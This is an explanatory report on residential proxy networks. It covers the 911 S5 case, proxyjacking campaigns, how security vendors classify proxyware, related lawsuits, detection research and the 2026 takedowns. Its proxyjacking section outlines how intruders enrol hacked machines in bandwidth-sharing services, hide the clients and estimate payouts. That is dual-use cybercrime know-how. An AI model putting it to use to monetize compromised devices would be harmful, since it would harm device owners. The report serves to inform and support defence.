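Prosecutors have charged Wang with computer fraud and with conspiracies to commit computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. If convicted on every count, he faces up to 65 years in prison. That total includes 30 years for the wire fraud charge, instead of the usual 20, because prosecutors allege that the fraud affected a bank.

For the main computer-fraud charge, prosecutors allege that Wang compromised at least 236 computers in the Eastern District of Texas, where they filed the case. Damage to ten computers within a year would be enough, so they don't have to prove how many millions were compromised worldwide.

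The wire-fraud charge uses a more unusual argument, in which prosecutors say that households pay for the exclusive use of their IP addresses and that Wang took this from them by selling access to others. Prosecutors say he also deprived internet providers of their rights, since the providers hadn't agreed either. The argument could matter for bandwidth-sharing apps, whose users have agreed to share but whose internet providers often haven't. However, the owners in this case allegedly didn't know, so a conviction wouldn't settle whether an owner's consent is enough.

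As of August 2026, Wang was still in custody in Singapore, more than two years after his arrest. He had objected to extradition to the United States three times by 12 June 2024, according to *Man allegedly behind global malware network* (Wong, 2024). A Singapore court still has to hold a committal hearing to decide whether he can be extradited.

Much of the delay since then has involved a side dispute over belongings the police seized when they arrested Wang. They took 50 items, and in February 2025 he asked a magistrate to rule that they had seized 12 of them unlawfully, including phones, flash drives and a laptop. The magistrate refused. *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026) gives a Singapore High Court judge's reasons for rejecting his challenge to that decision. CNA's *Singapore court rejects application by Chinese suspect wanted in US* reports that the judge called the challenge "an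 appeal in disguise" and ordered Wang to pay S$8,000 in costs.

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, dismissed his further appeal on 9 July 2026 and published its reasons on 4 August in *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026). The judges held that the magistrate had no power to hear his complaint about the seizure. They also held that Singapore's police could generally rely on what the United States had told them about the items (Lum, 2026, *Cybercrime suspect fails in appeal to challenge police’s seizure of his belongings*). None of these rulings decided whether Wang ran 911 S5 or whether Singapore should extradite him.

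### What lasted and what depended on Wang

The malware was the most durable part of the network. It stayed on computers after the business closed and didn't need their owners' cooperation or attention. The relaunch suggests that some of those computers were still useful to Wang, but without a count it is weak evidence of how many.

The service kept at least 200,000 addresses on offer for years, even as individual computers came and went, and it survived the decline of ProxyGate by moving to other programs. But this took constant spending on servers, installations and disguises for the malware. Without someone to maintain it, the pool would have shrunk as owners replaced their computers and antivirus programs caught up.

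The rest of the business depended on a few people. The infected computers could not find customers or collect payments by themselves. Customers reached these exit nodes through Wang's servers and domains, and paid into accounts he controlled. He allegedly had help with the malware and the money, but prosecutors describe him as the person in charge throughout. When the service closed in 2022, customers lost access to all of its exit nodes at once.

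CloudRouter shows that an operator who loses a proxy business can build another, perhaps with some of the same computers. Because Wang allegedly ran CloudRouter too, it isn't evidence that the network could have carried on without him.

It is unclear from the 2024 operation whether arresting Wang alone would have shut down the network, because the authorities also seized the servers, domains and money. Without those seizures, an associate with access to the servers might have kept the service running. Wang, who had allegedly already started a second service, might have started a third if the authorities had seized everything but left him free. An outsider trying to revive the network would have needed a way to send commands to the infected computers, which the seizures made harder. It is unclear from the public documents whether the malware had any other way to find a new control server.

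## Proxyjacking: enrolling hacked servers for the payout

911 S5's alleged operator had to run servers, find customers and collect payments. An intruder can skip that work by enrolling hacked machines in an existing bandwidth-sharing service, which already has customers and pays whoever holds the account. Proxyjacking works like this:

1. The intruder opens an account with a bandwidth-sharing service, as any user would.
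2. The intruder gains control of somebody else's machine and installs the service's client, the app that does the relaying.
3. The client signs in to the intruder's account, and the machine starts relaying customers' traffic.
4. The service credits the account, and the intruder withdraws the money.

Intruders can install the same client that a willing user would. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a 2025 campaign against servers and found that the intruders' copy of a proxy SDK was identical to the one on the vendor's website.

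### Compared with mining cryptocurrency

Proxyjacking resembles an older crime, cryptojacking, in which an intruder uses a hacked machine to mine cryptocurrency. Mining keeps the processor busy, so the owner may notice that the machine is slow or hot, and nearly all monitoring software tracks processor use. Relaying other people's traffic needs very little processing. In *Proxyjacking*, an account of a campaign that the internet company Akamai observed, West (2023) argues that this low processor use removes cryptojacking's one significant drawback.

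But an exit node earns money only when a customer wants to use its address. Ten hacked machines can mine about ten times as much cryptocurrency as one, but ten machines behind one address are no more useful to proxy customers than a single machine. A fast server earns no more than a cheap television box if both relay the same traffic at the same rate.

Researchers disagree about whether intruders earn more from proxyjacking or from mining cryptocurrency on hacked servers. Morin (2023), writing for the cloud-security company Sysdig in *Proxyjacking Has Entered the Chat*, thinks the two bring in about the same each month and that proxyjacking may even earn more. Unit 42 says proxyjacking earns less but can go undetected for longer. Neither gives an intruder's actual earnings, and the comparison would change with the price of cryptocurrency. Intruders can do both at once, because mining uses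 the processor and relaying traffic uses the internet connection.

### Campaigns from 2021 to 2026

Brumaghin and Ventura, researchers at Cisco's Talos group, documented early cases in 2021. One piece of malware installed a copy of Honeygain altered to hide its windows and sign in to the intruder's account. If the owner closed it, it restarted within a minute. Another installed a cryptocurrency miner along with Honeygain and tried to add a password stealer, but failed because of a programming error.

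They also found fake Honeygain installers that contained the real app and a hidden miner. People who install a bandwidth-sharing app expect it to slow their computer down, so they have less reason to suspect a miner. The scheme doesn't seem to have made much money, since the miner in one of these installers earned only about 2.19 monero, a few hundred dollars at the time.

In 2023, Sysdig and Akamai each caught an intruder on a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers set up to be attacked. Sysdig's intruder installed the Pawns client and scheduled it to download and start again every ten minutes. Akamai's intruder used Peer2Profit, a similar service, and a Honeygain installation followed soon after. The script used in the Akamai attack also looked for bandwidth-sharing clients that earned money for other people and shut them down, so intruders can lose machines to rivals.

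That year, LevelBlue's *ProxyNation* described malware that silently installed a proxy program called DigitalPulse on Windows computers. Researchers found more than a thousand new samples of this malware in one week. The proxy company claimed to have more than 400,000 exit nodes, and LevelBlue said it was unclear how many came from malware. AhnLab's *DigitalPulse Proxyware Being Distributed Through Ad Pages* later treated the company's claimed total as a count of infected computers, reporting at least 400,000 infected Windows systems.

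AhnLab, a South Korean security company, has tracked one group or person it calls Larva-25012. AhnLab's *Proxyware Disguised as Notepad++ Tool*, from January 2026, says this intruder has installed DigitalPulse, Honeygain and another proxy program, Infatica, since at least 2024. Many victims were ordinary computer users looking for free video downloads or pirated software. The malware also installs a downloader that regularly checks the intruder's server for commands. AhnLab has seen the downloader install only proxyware, but the intruder could use it to install other programs.

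The server campaign that Unit 42 reported began in March 2025 and was still running when Unit 42 published its findings that August. In January 2026, Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* described a larger operation, in which the people behind the Kimwolf botnet installed a proxy SDK called Byteconnect on infected Android devices. Synthient concludes that they were paid for these installations. They also sold access to infected devices directly to proxy customers, so they didn't depend on one service's payouts.

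None of the published figures is a count of machines that intruders enrolled for the payout.

| Source | Proxy software | Largest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morin | Pawns | 23,000 | Servers with the security flaw that the intruder exploited |
| West | Peer2Profit, Honeygain | Over 1 million for each | Downloads of a ready-to-run copy, by anyone |
| LevelBlue | DigitalPulse | 400,000 | Exit nodes, according to the proxy company |
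| Unit 42 | An app and an SDK it doesn't name | 7,126 | Publicly reachable servers running the targeted software |
| Synthient | Byteconnect | Over 2 million | Devices in the Kimwolf botnet, with or without Byteconnect |

### One income estimate, reworked

Pawns' earnings calculator showed $9.60 a month for one address shared around the clock. Morin multiplied this by the roughly 23,000 vulnerable servers to estimate that a large campaign could earn more than $220,000 a month. A campaign with 100 addresses would earn nearly $1,000 a month.

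The larger figure depends on one intruder taking over every vulnerable server, each server having its own address and staying online all month, and Pawns accepting them all. The last condition is doubtful, because in Sysdig's own test the Pawns client didn't work properly on servers rented from Amazon or OVHcloud. Many of the 23,000 servers were probably in data centres too, and Pawns would have refused them.

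Peer2Profit accepts data-centre addresses but pays only 10 cents a gigabyte for them, compared with 28 cents for household addresses, according to Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product*. An intruder with *M* machines that each relay *V* gigabytes a month, at *w* dollars per gigabyte, earns *M* × *V* × *w* dollars a month.

The next table applies the 10-cent rate to two levels of traffic. Techjury's figure for a typical Honeygain device is 60 gigabytes a month, while the American Honeygain machines in the Huang study handled about 10.

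| Machines | Morin's estimate | At 60 GB each | At 10 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | $220,800 | $138,000 | $23,000 |
| 100 | $960 | $600 | $100 |

The rates are more recent than Morin's estimate, and Peer2Profit may have paid more or less in 2023. The top row is too optimistic because it assumes enough customers. Silent Push counted 38,762 data-centre addresses over three days at Astroproxy, which resells Peer2Profit's bandwidth. Another 23,000 servers would enlarge that pool by more than half without adding customers, so each machine would probably relay less. The bottom row is closer to the size of the skynox7 campaign, in which GreyNoise documented 143 devices.

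Earning more also makes a hacked server easier to notice, because it has to relay more traffic. Morin suggests that an owner probably wouldn't notice one gigabyte spread over a month, but this would earn only ten cents at Peer2Profit's data-centre rate. To earn $9.60 in a month, the server would have to relay 96 gigabytes, or more than three a day. The traffic may also appear on the victim's bill, since Amazon charges for data that leaves its cloud servers.

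### What the operator sees

When a hacked machine joins, the operator sees a valid account, an address it can sell and a client that relays traffic properly. A willing user's laptop would look much the same. The operator can't see who installed the client or whether that person had permission to use the machine.

A permission screen doesn't solve this, because the intruder can accept or remove it. The altered Honeygain client in the Talos study never showed its main window, and other malware turned off Windows notifications before starting the app. There may also be nobody watching a server's screen.

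With SDKs, the operator relies even more on others' assurances, because the developer or distributor is supposed to have obtained the machine owner's consent. In the campaign Unit 42 reported, the intruders started the SDK with an app key, which the service presumably used to determine whom to pay. A valid key identifies an account with the service but doesn't show that the machine's owner consented.

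Operators do have some clues that machines were hacked, though. The malware that installed DigitalPulse sent the proxy company's server a code identifying who had distributed each copy, so the company could have looked into any distributor that brought in suspicious numbers of machines. West notes that bandwidth-sharing companies often don't ask where new exit nodes come from. They have little financial reason to, since they can sell a hacked machine's traffic for as much as a willing user's.

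An operator that has been warned can no longer claim not to know. Byteconnect's marketing promised "clean, ethical monetization", but when Synthient connected to the network, Synthient saw a surge of attempts to log in to email servers and websites with stolen passwords. It notified Plainproxies, which distributes the SDK, and got no reply. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) also asked the company's chief executive for an interview, without success. The SDK was still running on compromised devices when Synthient published its findings.

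### Account limits and address checks

Honeygain's limit on devices per account has some effect. Brumaghin and Ventura examined the messages between one infected computer and Honeygain's servers and found that the intruder's account already had too many devices. But they point out that nothing stops an intruder from opening more accounts. At the current limit of ten devices, 100 machines would need ten accounts. If each machine earned $6 a month, every account would reach Honeygain's $20 withdrawal minimum in about ten days.

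Refusing data-centre addresses keeps out many hacked servers, as Sysdig's test of Pawns showed, but it doesn't establish whether a machine's owner has consented. Morin suspects that Pawns refuses these addresses mainly because household ones are worth more to customers. All three services in the Huang study accepted servers at a university, so a hacked machine there could have passed too. The check may also make household computers more attractive to intruders, since they pass it easily and, at Peer2Profit, earn nearly three times as much per gigabyte as servers.

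After the Talos findings, Honeygain told TechRadar that it had made several changes to prevent abuse (*This devious cyberattack might be selling off your internet bandwidth*). Four years later, AhnLab was still finding Honeygain's code on hacked Korean computers. AhnLab's *Proxyware Malware Being Distributed on YouTube Video Download Site* reports that Honeygain and another SDK company, Appsalt, denied any involvement in the attacks, said they had strict verification controls, and said they hadn't benefited. The last claim could be true if they blocked the machines before any customer used them, or gave the money back. Otherwise, they would have earned money from every gigabyte they sold.

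Peer2Profit went further and stopped offering its SDK, at least officially. Silent Push thinks it probably did so because criminals were using networks of infected computers to install the SDK in bulk. Withdrawing it made it harder for a dishonest developer to get, but the phone and Mac apps are still available.

These cases show that some intruders get past the checks, but not how many the checks stop. Researchers mostly find the malware that intruders use, and may see no trace of a rejected account. Nobody can judge how well the checks work until operators publish how many accounts they close and why.

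### Consent from the wrong person

People also enrol other people's machines without hacking them. Brumaghin and Ventura found Honeygain users who said they had installed the app on the computers of relatives or acquaintances to earn more. Others had reportedly installed it at work, a practice that Peer2Profit's FAQ encouraged. In these cases, the person who accepted the terms knew what the app did, but the computer or connection belonged to someone else.

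An operator can therefore ask every new user for permission and still be wrong to claim that every device owner opted in. It can truthfully say only that someone accepted the terms under each account. IPRoyal claimed that the addresses it gets through Pawns were "100% ethically sourced", but Sysdig watched an intruder enrol a hacked machine in Pawns.

Resellers then repeat the claim to their own customers. Astroproxy advertises more than 50 million "ethically sourced" proxies. When Silent Push enrolled a test device in Peer2Profit, the device's address appeared in Astroproxy's pool about ten minutes later. Silent Push had agreed to share its connection, but a hacked machine running the same client could have entered the pool the same way.

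Nobody has measured what share of the exit nodes in paid networks belongs to people who never agreed to take part. Bitsight describes hijacked devices as a "massive, hidden segment" of the supply, but that phrase covers both networks built entirely from malware and paid services that intruders abuse.

A low price can sometimes be a warning that a proxy network includes hacked machines. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Maskify, a seller that Synthient links to Kimwolf, charges 30 cents a gigabyte. Synthient argues that proxies this cheap can't be ethically sourced and that resellers know it. That price would leave only two cents a gigabyte after paying users Peer2Profit's rate for a household address, but 20 cents after paying Honeygain's rate, so it's a reason for suspicion but not proof. Honeygain's low payout also makes it harder for customers to tell a cheap network of willing users from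 one that includes hacked machines.

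## How security software classifies proxyware and whether owners can remove it

Security software can remove proxyware from a household's devices, but how it handles a program depends on the vendor's classification. Vendors separate malware from potentially unwanted applications (PUAs), which some call potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). The relay code alone doesn't determine the classification, because an intruder can install the same client that a willing user installs. Vendors also consider what the program's maker told the owner, whether the owner agreed, and how easily the owner can remove it.

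### Where vendors draw the line

Microsoft defines malware as software that compromises a user's security, for example by stealing personal information, locking the device until the owner pays a ransom, or using the device to send spam. It classifies programs that take away an owner's choice or control as "unwanted software", a less serious category. A program falls into this category if it doesn't give prominent notice of what it does, hides that it is running, or is not straightforward to uninstall.

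Microsoft defines PUAs by type instead. Its list includes programs that show advertisements, bundle other programs or try to evade security products. In April 2026, the list had no category for proxyware. It included cryptocurrency miners only on business computers, which suggests that Microsoft leaves home users to decide whether to run one. Running a bandwidth-sharing app involves a similar decision. However, Microsoft can also label a program a PUA because other trusted vendors detect it, so a bandwidth-sharing app could still get the label.

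McAfee (2022) explicitly forbids software from installing a proxy without the user's informed consent, and requires uninstallers to remove every working part of the program. But it accepts consent obtained through a licence agreement or privacy policy. Since few people read licence agreements, this is hard to reconcile with its rule that users must have a "meaningful and accurate understanding" of the software.

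McAfee also warns that it may flag every version of a program if distributors spread it by objectionable methods, because its scanner may not be able to tell the good copies from the bad. Intruders have installed Honeygain, for example, on hacked computers, so someone who chose to install it could also get a warning.

The criteria in Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* mostly concern deceptive advertising and sales tactics, though they include difficulty removing the software. Malwarebytes also lists some programs that don't fit the criteria neatly, explaining that "we use our judgment", and it has done so with proxyware. According to Malwarebytes' *PUP.Optional.BrightData*, people usually install Bright Data's software themselves, as a proxy or VPN app. Malwarebytes still labels it a PUP and blocks the installation so that users can make an informed choice.

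### Three invented programs

Three hypothetical programs show how these criteria work in practice. All of them relay strangers' traffic.

- A paid app explains on its first screen that businesses will use the owner's home connection. It shows an icon while it runs, and it uninstalls completely.
- A free game contains a proxy SDK. Its licence terms mention "sharing network resources with partners", and the relay keeps running after the player closes the game. Deleting the game deletes the relay.
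- A free VPN explains its relay as clearly as the paid app does, but when the owner uninstalls the VPN, the relay stays behind and keeps running.

The table gives the likeliest label under each vendor's published criteria. An analyst at any of these companies could reach a different verdict.

| Program | Microsoft | McAfee | Malwarebytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid app | None, unless other vendors detect it | None | Possibly a PUP |
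| Game | Unwanted software | Probably a PUP | Probably a PUP |
| VPN | Unwanted software | PUP | PUP |

The paid app meets the published rules on notice and removal, but Malwarebytes might still flag it, as it flags Bright Data's software.

The game is the hardest to judge. Its maker could point out that McAfee accepts licence agreements as consent, but this licence doesn't tell players that strangers' traffic will go out through the family's connection, and nothing on the screen shows that the relay is running. The game more clearly fails Microsoft's test of prominent notice.

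McAfee generally doesn't block VPNs as long as they follow its other rules, but this one breaks the rule on uninstalling. The owner agreed to the relay at first, but has withdrawn that agreement in the clearest way most people know, by uninstalling the VPN. If the leftover program also let an outsider control the computer, as 911 S5's software allegedly did, it would fit Microsoft's description of a backdoor, which is a type of malware.

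### What the label changes

F-Secure, a Finnish security company, automatically blocks and removes harmful files but puts potentially unwanted applications (PUAs) in a separate category. Microsoft makes a similar distinction. Its Defender antivirus program is designed to stop malware before it can infect a device, but for a PUA, Windows can warn the owner and let them decide whether to install it.

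According to Microsoft, when PUA blocking is on, Defender stops the owner from downloading, moving, running or installing the file, quarantines it and shows a notification that begins with "PUA:". In audit mode, Defender records the program but takes no action against it.

Microsoft's guidance is inconsistent about whether home users get blocking or audit mode by default. *Potentially unwanted apps are blocked by default* dates automatic blocking to August 2021, but Microsoft's technical documentation gives audit mode as the default for computers outside its business security services. Audit mode would leave a proxyware relay running without telling the owner. Owners can check the setting in the Windows Security app, under "Reputation-based protection".

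An owner who wants to keep a flagged program can make an exception for it. In Malwarebytes' software, the owner adds the program's folder to an allow list and may need a separate exception to let the program connect to the internet. Someone running a bandwidth-sharing app might need both, because the app earns nothing if it can't connect.

On a work computer, the employer may decide whether proxyware can stay. An administrator can turn on PUA blocking across the organisation and prevent employees from turning it off, so someone who installed Honeygain at the office for extra money could lose it.

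Vendors can also act on many machines at once. When a vendor adds a program to its definitions, its software detects that program on each customer's computer after the next update. Malwarebytes (2016) claimed to have removed about 500 million "traces" of PUPs a month in the previous year. The number of programs was probably much lower, because one program can leave many traces. Nobody had to visit a computer or get a court's permission to remove them.

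### Whether software makers can stop a vendor

A software maker can lose most of its users because of security software's label, so some makers have gone to court. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that provide tools for blocking material that they or their users consider "objectionable".

Zango, a company that offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements while they browsed, tested that protection. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. Zango objected that it installed its programs only with users' consent and made them easy to remove. It also claimed that Kaspersky gave users no workable way to keep them. According to Zango, users who dismissed one warning got another each time the program went online, the checkbox that should have stopped the warnings didn't work,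 and people eventually gave up.

In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that section 230 made Kaspersky immune from Zango's lawsuit. The court didn't need to decide how dangerous Zango's programs were. Zango's emphasis on consent was less impressive because a 2006 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, already required it to get express consent and provide an effective way to uninstall.

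Zango's users got something free in return for seeing advertisements, much as users of a free VPN may get the service in return for relaying traffic. The ruling therefore gives US vendors a good argument that they can block proxyware even when users have agreed to run it.

The immunity is weaker when the vendor and the software maker compete. Malwarebytes began labelling programs from Enigma, a rival security company, as PUPs and threats in October 2016. Enigma alleged that this was retaliation for its lawsuit against a software review site affiliated with Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes had announced stricter criteria for PUPs on 5 October, which could explain the timing without retaliation, although a company could also tighten its criteria to target a rival.

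The Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that section 230 doesn't protect a vendor that blocks software for anticompetitive reasons. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Ninth Circuit then decided in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023) that "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact when a security company uses them about a competitor's program, so Enigma could sue over them as false advertising. It found "potentially unwanted program" too vague to count as a factual claim. One judge dissented, warning that security companies might now face liability whenever a court disagreed with how they classified a program. The law professor Eric Goldman also criticizes the rulings in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*.

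The case then went back to the district court, where Malwarebytes argued that it had published its definitions, so a reasonable customer wouldn't take the labels to mean that Enigma's programs were malware (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*).

These rulings make "PUP" a safer label for proxyware than "malicious". A proxy operator would also have trouble using the 2019 decision, because proxy operators don't normally compete with antivirus companies. Free VPNs are a possible exception. Several antivirus companies sell their own VPNs, so the maker of a free VPN with a relay inside could claim that one of them was trying to get rid of a cheaper rival.

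Some disputes over detections never reach court. In PC Matic's *PC Pitstop Addresses Claims Made By Malwarebytes*, the company complains that Malwarebytes labelled its products PUPs but spared similar ones. It suspects this was retaliation for an article about Malwarebytes' poor results in an independent test. Other companies change their software. Chemtable Software's *Reg Organizer And Antivirus False Positive* (2018, later updated) describes how Malwarebytes automatically deleted all the files of its Windows maintenance program. In August 2020, Chemtable turned off a disputed feature by default, and the detection ended. A proxy operator could likewise improve its permission screen or uninstaller, which would benefit device owners.

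### Recognising proxy code in Android apps

To label a game as proxyware, a security vendor has to find the proxy code inside it. Mi and colleagues searched for an SDK's distinctive names, but this method works badly when an operator changes those names. Clark and colleagues found such names in every IPIDEA app they collected but in only 19% of the Oxylabs apps, because Oxylabs' SDK uses different names for different publishers.

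In a study from April 2026, which they have since revised, they tried to identify the operator from the structure of the code. Their method has four steps:

1. Software takes the app apart and maps which functions call which others, and how the code branches within each function.
2. It gives each point on these maps a tag, based for example on the function's name, and then combines the tag with those of neighbouring points. It does this twice, so the final tags describe small neighbourhoods of code.
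3. It condenses the counts of these tags into a list of 2,048 numbers for each app.
4. A statistical model learns which patterns of numbers go with which operator's SDK.

The researchers began their dataset with apps from the 2021 study by Mi and colleagues, then looked for others that shared code files with them. They found 1,736 more but discarded 675 because the shared file held only a common component, such as Facebook's advertising code. They also added newer apps, including some linked to IPIDEA, for a total of 3,781 apps from eight operators. Luminati and MonkeySocks accounted for 85% of them.

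The researchers scored the model with a measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of apps assigned to an operator that really belong to it) with recall *R* (the share of the operator's apps that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The model's average score across the eight operators was 0.950, where 1 is perfect. But some of the test apps were closely related to apps it had trained on, such as another version of the same game. When the researchers kept related apps together in either the training set or the test set, the score fell to 0.722. This lower score better indicates how the model would handle an app from an unfamiliar developer.

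A simpler method, which lists the Android functions and web addresses in an app's code, scored 0.951 and 0.786 on the same two tests. The map of connections therefore added little. Most of the useful information seems to come from which functions an app contains.

Finding proxy apps among ordinary ones is harder than telling operators apart. When the model was set to flag 95% of known proxy apps, it also assigned 5.2% of a sample of ordinary Google Play apps to a proxy operator. If one app in a thousand contained proxy code, a scan of a million apps would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 52,000, so fewer than 2% of the warnings would be right.

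The model also misses operators that weren't in its training data. A version trained without Luminati apps flagged only 7% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. Renaming the functions in an app, which developers can do with free tools, changed 70% of the main model's answers. The researchers found a way to make the method ignore names, but this made it less accurate. Because they examined apps without running them, they couldn't have caught code that an app downloads later, as some of the television games do.

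A vendor could sensibly use this model to choose which apps an analyst should examine, but not to delete apps automatically. The researchers also found 41 app versions containing SDKs from two to four operators, including one football app with four. Deleting that app would stop all four relays, but an owner who only refused one operator's permission request might leave the other three running.

### What Play Protect can reach

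Google Play Protect, the security scanner on Android devices that come with Google's services, checks apps during installation and scans the device regularly afterwards. It also covers apps from outside Google Play, and can warn the owner about a harmful app, disable it or remove it. After disrupting IPIDEA, Google announced that Play Protect would warn owners about apps known to contain IPIDEA's SDKs, remove those apps and block new installations.

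This goes further than a store ban, which stops new downloads but leaves existing copies in place. It also doesn't depend on owners having heard of IPIDEA or recognising the SDK's name.

Play Protect doesn't cover Android devices without Google's services, including many cheap television boxes whose makers use the free, open-source version of Android. It also doesn't cover Windows computers, iPhones, or LG, Samsung and Roku televisions. IPIDEA's SDKs also ran on some of these devices, so Google could clean up only part of IPIDEA's network through Play Protect. Owners can also switch Play Protect off, and removing an app doesn't help for long if the device's firmware (its built-in system software) reinstalls it.

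### Four obstacles to removal

Proxyware stays on devices for different reasons, and a solution to one may do nothing about another.

IC3 (2026), the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, warns that many people don't realise somebody else could be using their connection. A notification on the device that proxyware is present is more useful to these owners than removal instructions like the FBI's for 911 S5, which they would have to go looking for.

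Some owners know they are running proxyware and want to keep earning from it. A warning may not change their minds, and they can add an exception for the app in their security software. Trend Micro's *The Rise of Residential Proxies Appendix* assumes that most people who agree to install a residential proxy don't understand the full risk. If so, a better explanation might persuade some of them to remove it. Others would still reasonably keep it, and there is no obvious reason to overrule them.

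Proxyware is sometimes hard to remove. On Sysdig's decoy machine, for example, deleting the Pawns client would have achieved very little without also deleting the intruder's schedule for reinstalling it. Security software can help by looking for leftover pieces, but only on devices that can run it, and most owners can't install an antivirus program on a television.

Outsiders also often have no authority to remove proxyware. A researcher who spots an exit node can report it, but neither the researcher nor the website that receives the traffic has a general right to enter a household's device and remove a program. An antivirus vendor can act because the owner installed its software, and Google can act because Play Protect came with the phone. The proxy operator may be able to switch the relay off remotely, but it earns money while the relay is running.

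Several of these obstacles can occur on one device. If a parent has installed proxyware on the family computer to earn money, others in the household may not know about it or have permission to remove it.

### Whether consent makes code harder to remove

Code that people have agreed to run is in some ways harder for outsiders to remove than malware. F-Secure deletes malware automatically, but vendors often leave the final decision on removing a potentially unwanted application to the owner. A clear record of consent also weakens the case for removing the program against the owner's wishes. *Zango* limits this advantage, though, because Kaspersky was free to block programs that users had allegedly agreed to.

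Removal is usually easier when the owner consented to the installation. Someone who knowingly installed a bandwidth-sharing app knows its name and where to find it, and can uninstall it without help from a vendor or the police. They can withdraw permission quickly at any time, and have little reason to keep the app if the payments stop or they find a better use for their connection.

Owners have no such control over malware, but more people are willing to remove it for them. A malware operator has to keep disguising the program, as the operator of 911 S5 allegedly did.

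The invented game with a clause in its licence may be harder to remove than either the paid app or outright malware. Its maker can claim that players agreed, which could make a vendor or an app store hesitate to act, and players who don't remember agreeing don't know there is anything to remove. This is only an inference from who can remove each kind of program, because nobody seems to have measured how long each kind stays on household devices.

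## What shutting down a proxy network removes and what survives

Removing proxyware one household at a time is slow, so technology companies and police also try to shut down whole networks. In 2026 they cut several operators off from millions of devices, but much of the code stayed on the devices.

### What a takedown can hit

A proxy network depends on seven things, and an operator who loses one of them may still have the rest.

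| Target | What the operator loses | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Control domains | The names devices use to find its servers | Code on the devices, and any backup domain in that code |
| Servers | The machines that send instructions and traffic | Domains, which can lead to new servers |
| Sales sites | A way to sell access | Devices and resellers |
| Apps | New installations | Copies already on devices |
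| Payment | Money for hosting and recruitment | Devices and customers |
| People | Whoever runs and repairs the network | Associates with access to it |
| Code on devices | The exit nodes themselves | Ways of recruiting new ones |

Domains usually matter more than individual servers because an operator can easily replace servers, as in IPIDEA's network. An operator who loses the domains needs another way to tell the devices where to connect. A backup domain in the code or another program on the device that can deliver an update would work.

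Freezing an operator's money makes it harder to rebuild a proxy network, although it doesn't disconnect any devices. In March 2026, authorities shut down SocksEscort, a proxy service that ran on hacked routers. According to Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud* (2026), they seized 34 domains and 23 servers, disconnected the infected routers and froze about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. SocksEscort was small, with about 8,000 routers on offer in February 2026.

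Arresting people is slower, and it matters because operators can start again, as 911 S5's alleged operator did with CloudRouter.

### Four operations compared

The four largest operations of 2026 affected different parts of the networks. "Partly" in the last row means Google's Play Protect scanner acted on the Android devices it could reach.

| Target | IPIDEA, January | Dutch action, May | NetNut, July | XCPE, November |
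|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control domains | Yes | Not reported | Yes, hundreds | Yes, including partners' domains |
| Servers | Not reported | Yes, 200 | Yes | Yes |
| Sales sites | Yes | No | Partly at first | Not reported |
| Apps | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| People or companies | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Ban on the manufacturer |
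| Code on devices | Partly | No | Partly | No removal reported |

Google announced its action against IPIDEA on 28 January. iTnews reports that Google worked with Cloudflare, Spur and Black Lotus Labs, the research division of the network company Lumen. They took down the domains that controlled IPIDEA's devices and those that advertised its software. Dubois writes in *Google Disrupts 10+ IPIDEA-Related Chinese Proxy Providers* that the websites of LunaProxy, ABCProxy and other IPIDEA brands went offline, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that IPIDEA would probably lose more than nine million devices.

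Lumen's Chris Formosa later said that IPIDEA had offered nearly ten million devices a day, so the forecast loss of nine million would have left it with about a tenth of them. In June, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that IPIDEA's numbers had "dwindled" but gave no new count.

IPIDEA denied ever running a botnet and asked Google to join it in a compliance review. It also admitted that some resellers didn't carry out the customer checks it required, according to iTnews' *Global proxy operator IPIDEA denies Google's malicious intent allegations*.

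The Dutch operation in late May targeted servers instead. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) reports that 200 servers in the Netherlands controlled at least 17 million infected devices. The police seized several servers for investigation, and the hosting company took the botnet offline.

NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identifies the network as ASOCKS, a residential proxy service, but the NCSC's statement doesn't name the network. The link is plausible because the security company HUMAN had already connected ASOCKS to Proxylib, proxy code in harmless-looking Android apps (HotHardware, *17 Million Devices Just Got Rescued From A Massive Global Botnet*).

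ASOCKS's website stayed up after the operation, and Risky Bulletin's *Dutch police take down giant botnet of 17 million devices* reported that it was unclear whether parts of the botnet had survived. Investigators haven't explained how all 17 million devices became infected, so it's hard to tell whether the network could still add new ones. Gridinsoft's *Dutch Botnet Takedown Cuts Off 17M Devices* notes that the operation didn't remove malware from every device and that the authorities published no list of victims. Most owners therefore had no way to learn that they should check their devices.

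### NetNut, Popa and Alarum

Unlike the other networks, NetNut belongs to a public company, the NASDAQ-listed Israeli firm Alarum Technologies. In June 2026, researchers linked NetNut to Popa, a four-year-old botnet mainly of cheap Android television boxes. Popa's software does little except keep a connection open and relay traffic on request.

Domain names provided the first link between Popa and NetNut. In 2025 the Chinese security company XLAB published at least nine domains that controlled Popa's devices. In May 2026 the security firm Qurium found some of the same domains while investigating scraping from more than 1.4 million addresses. Another of Popa's control domains, ninjatech.io, shared its name with a company founded by Moishi Kramer, NetNut's vice president of research and development.

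Kramer told Krebs on Security that Ninjatech had closed about five years earlier, after selling an SDK named Popa that was meant to run only with the user's consent. He said he had no control over the domain or what buyers did with the code, and didn't know who had registered the newer domains. He also denied that NetNut operated the botnet.

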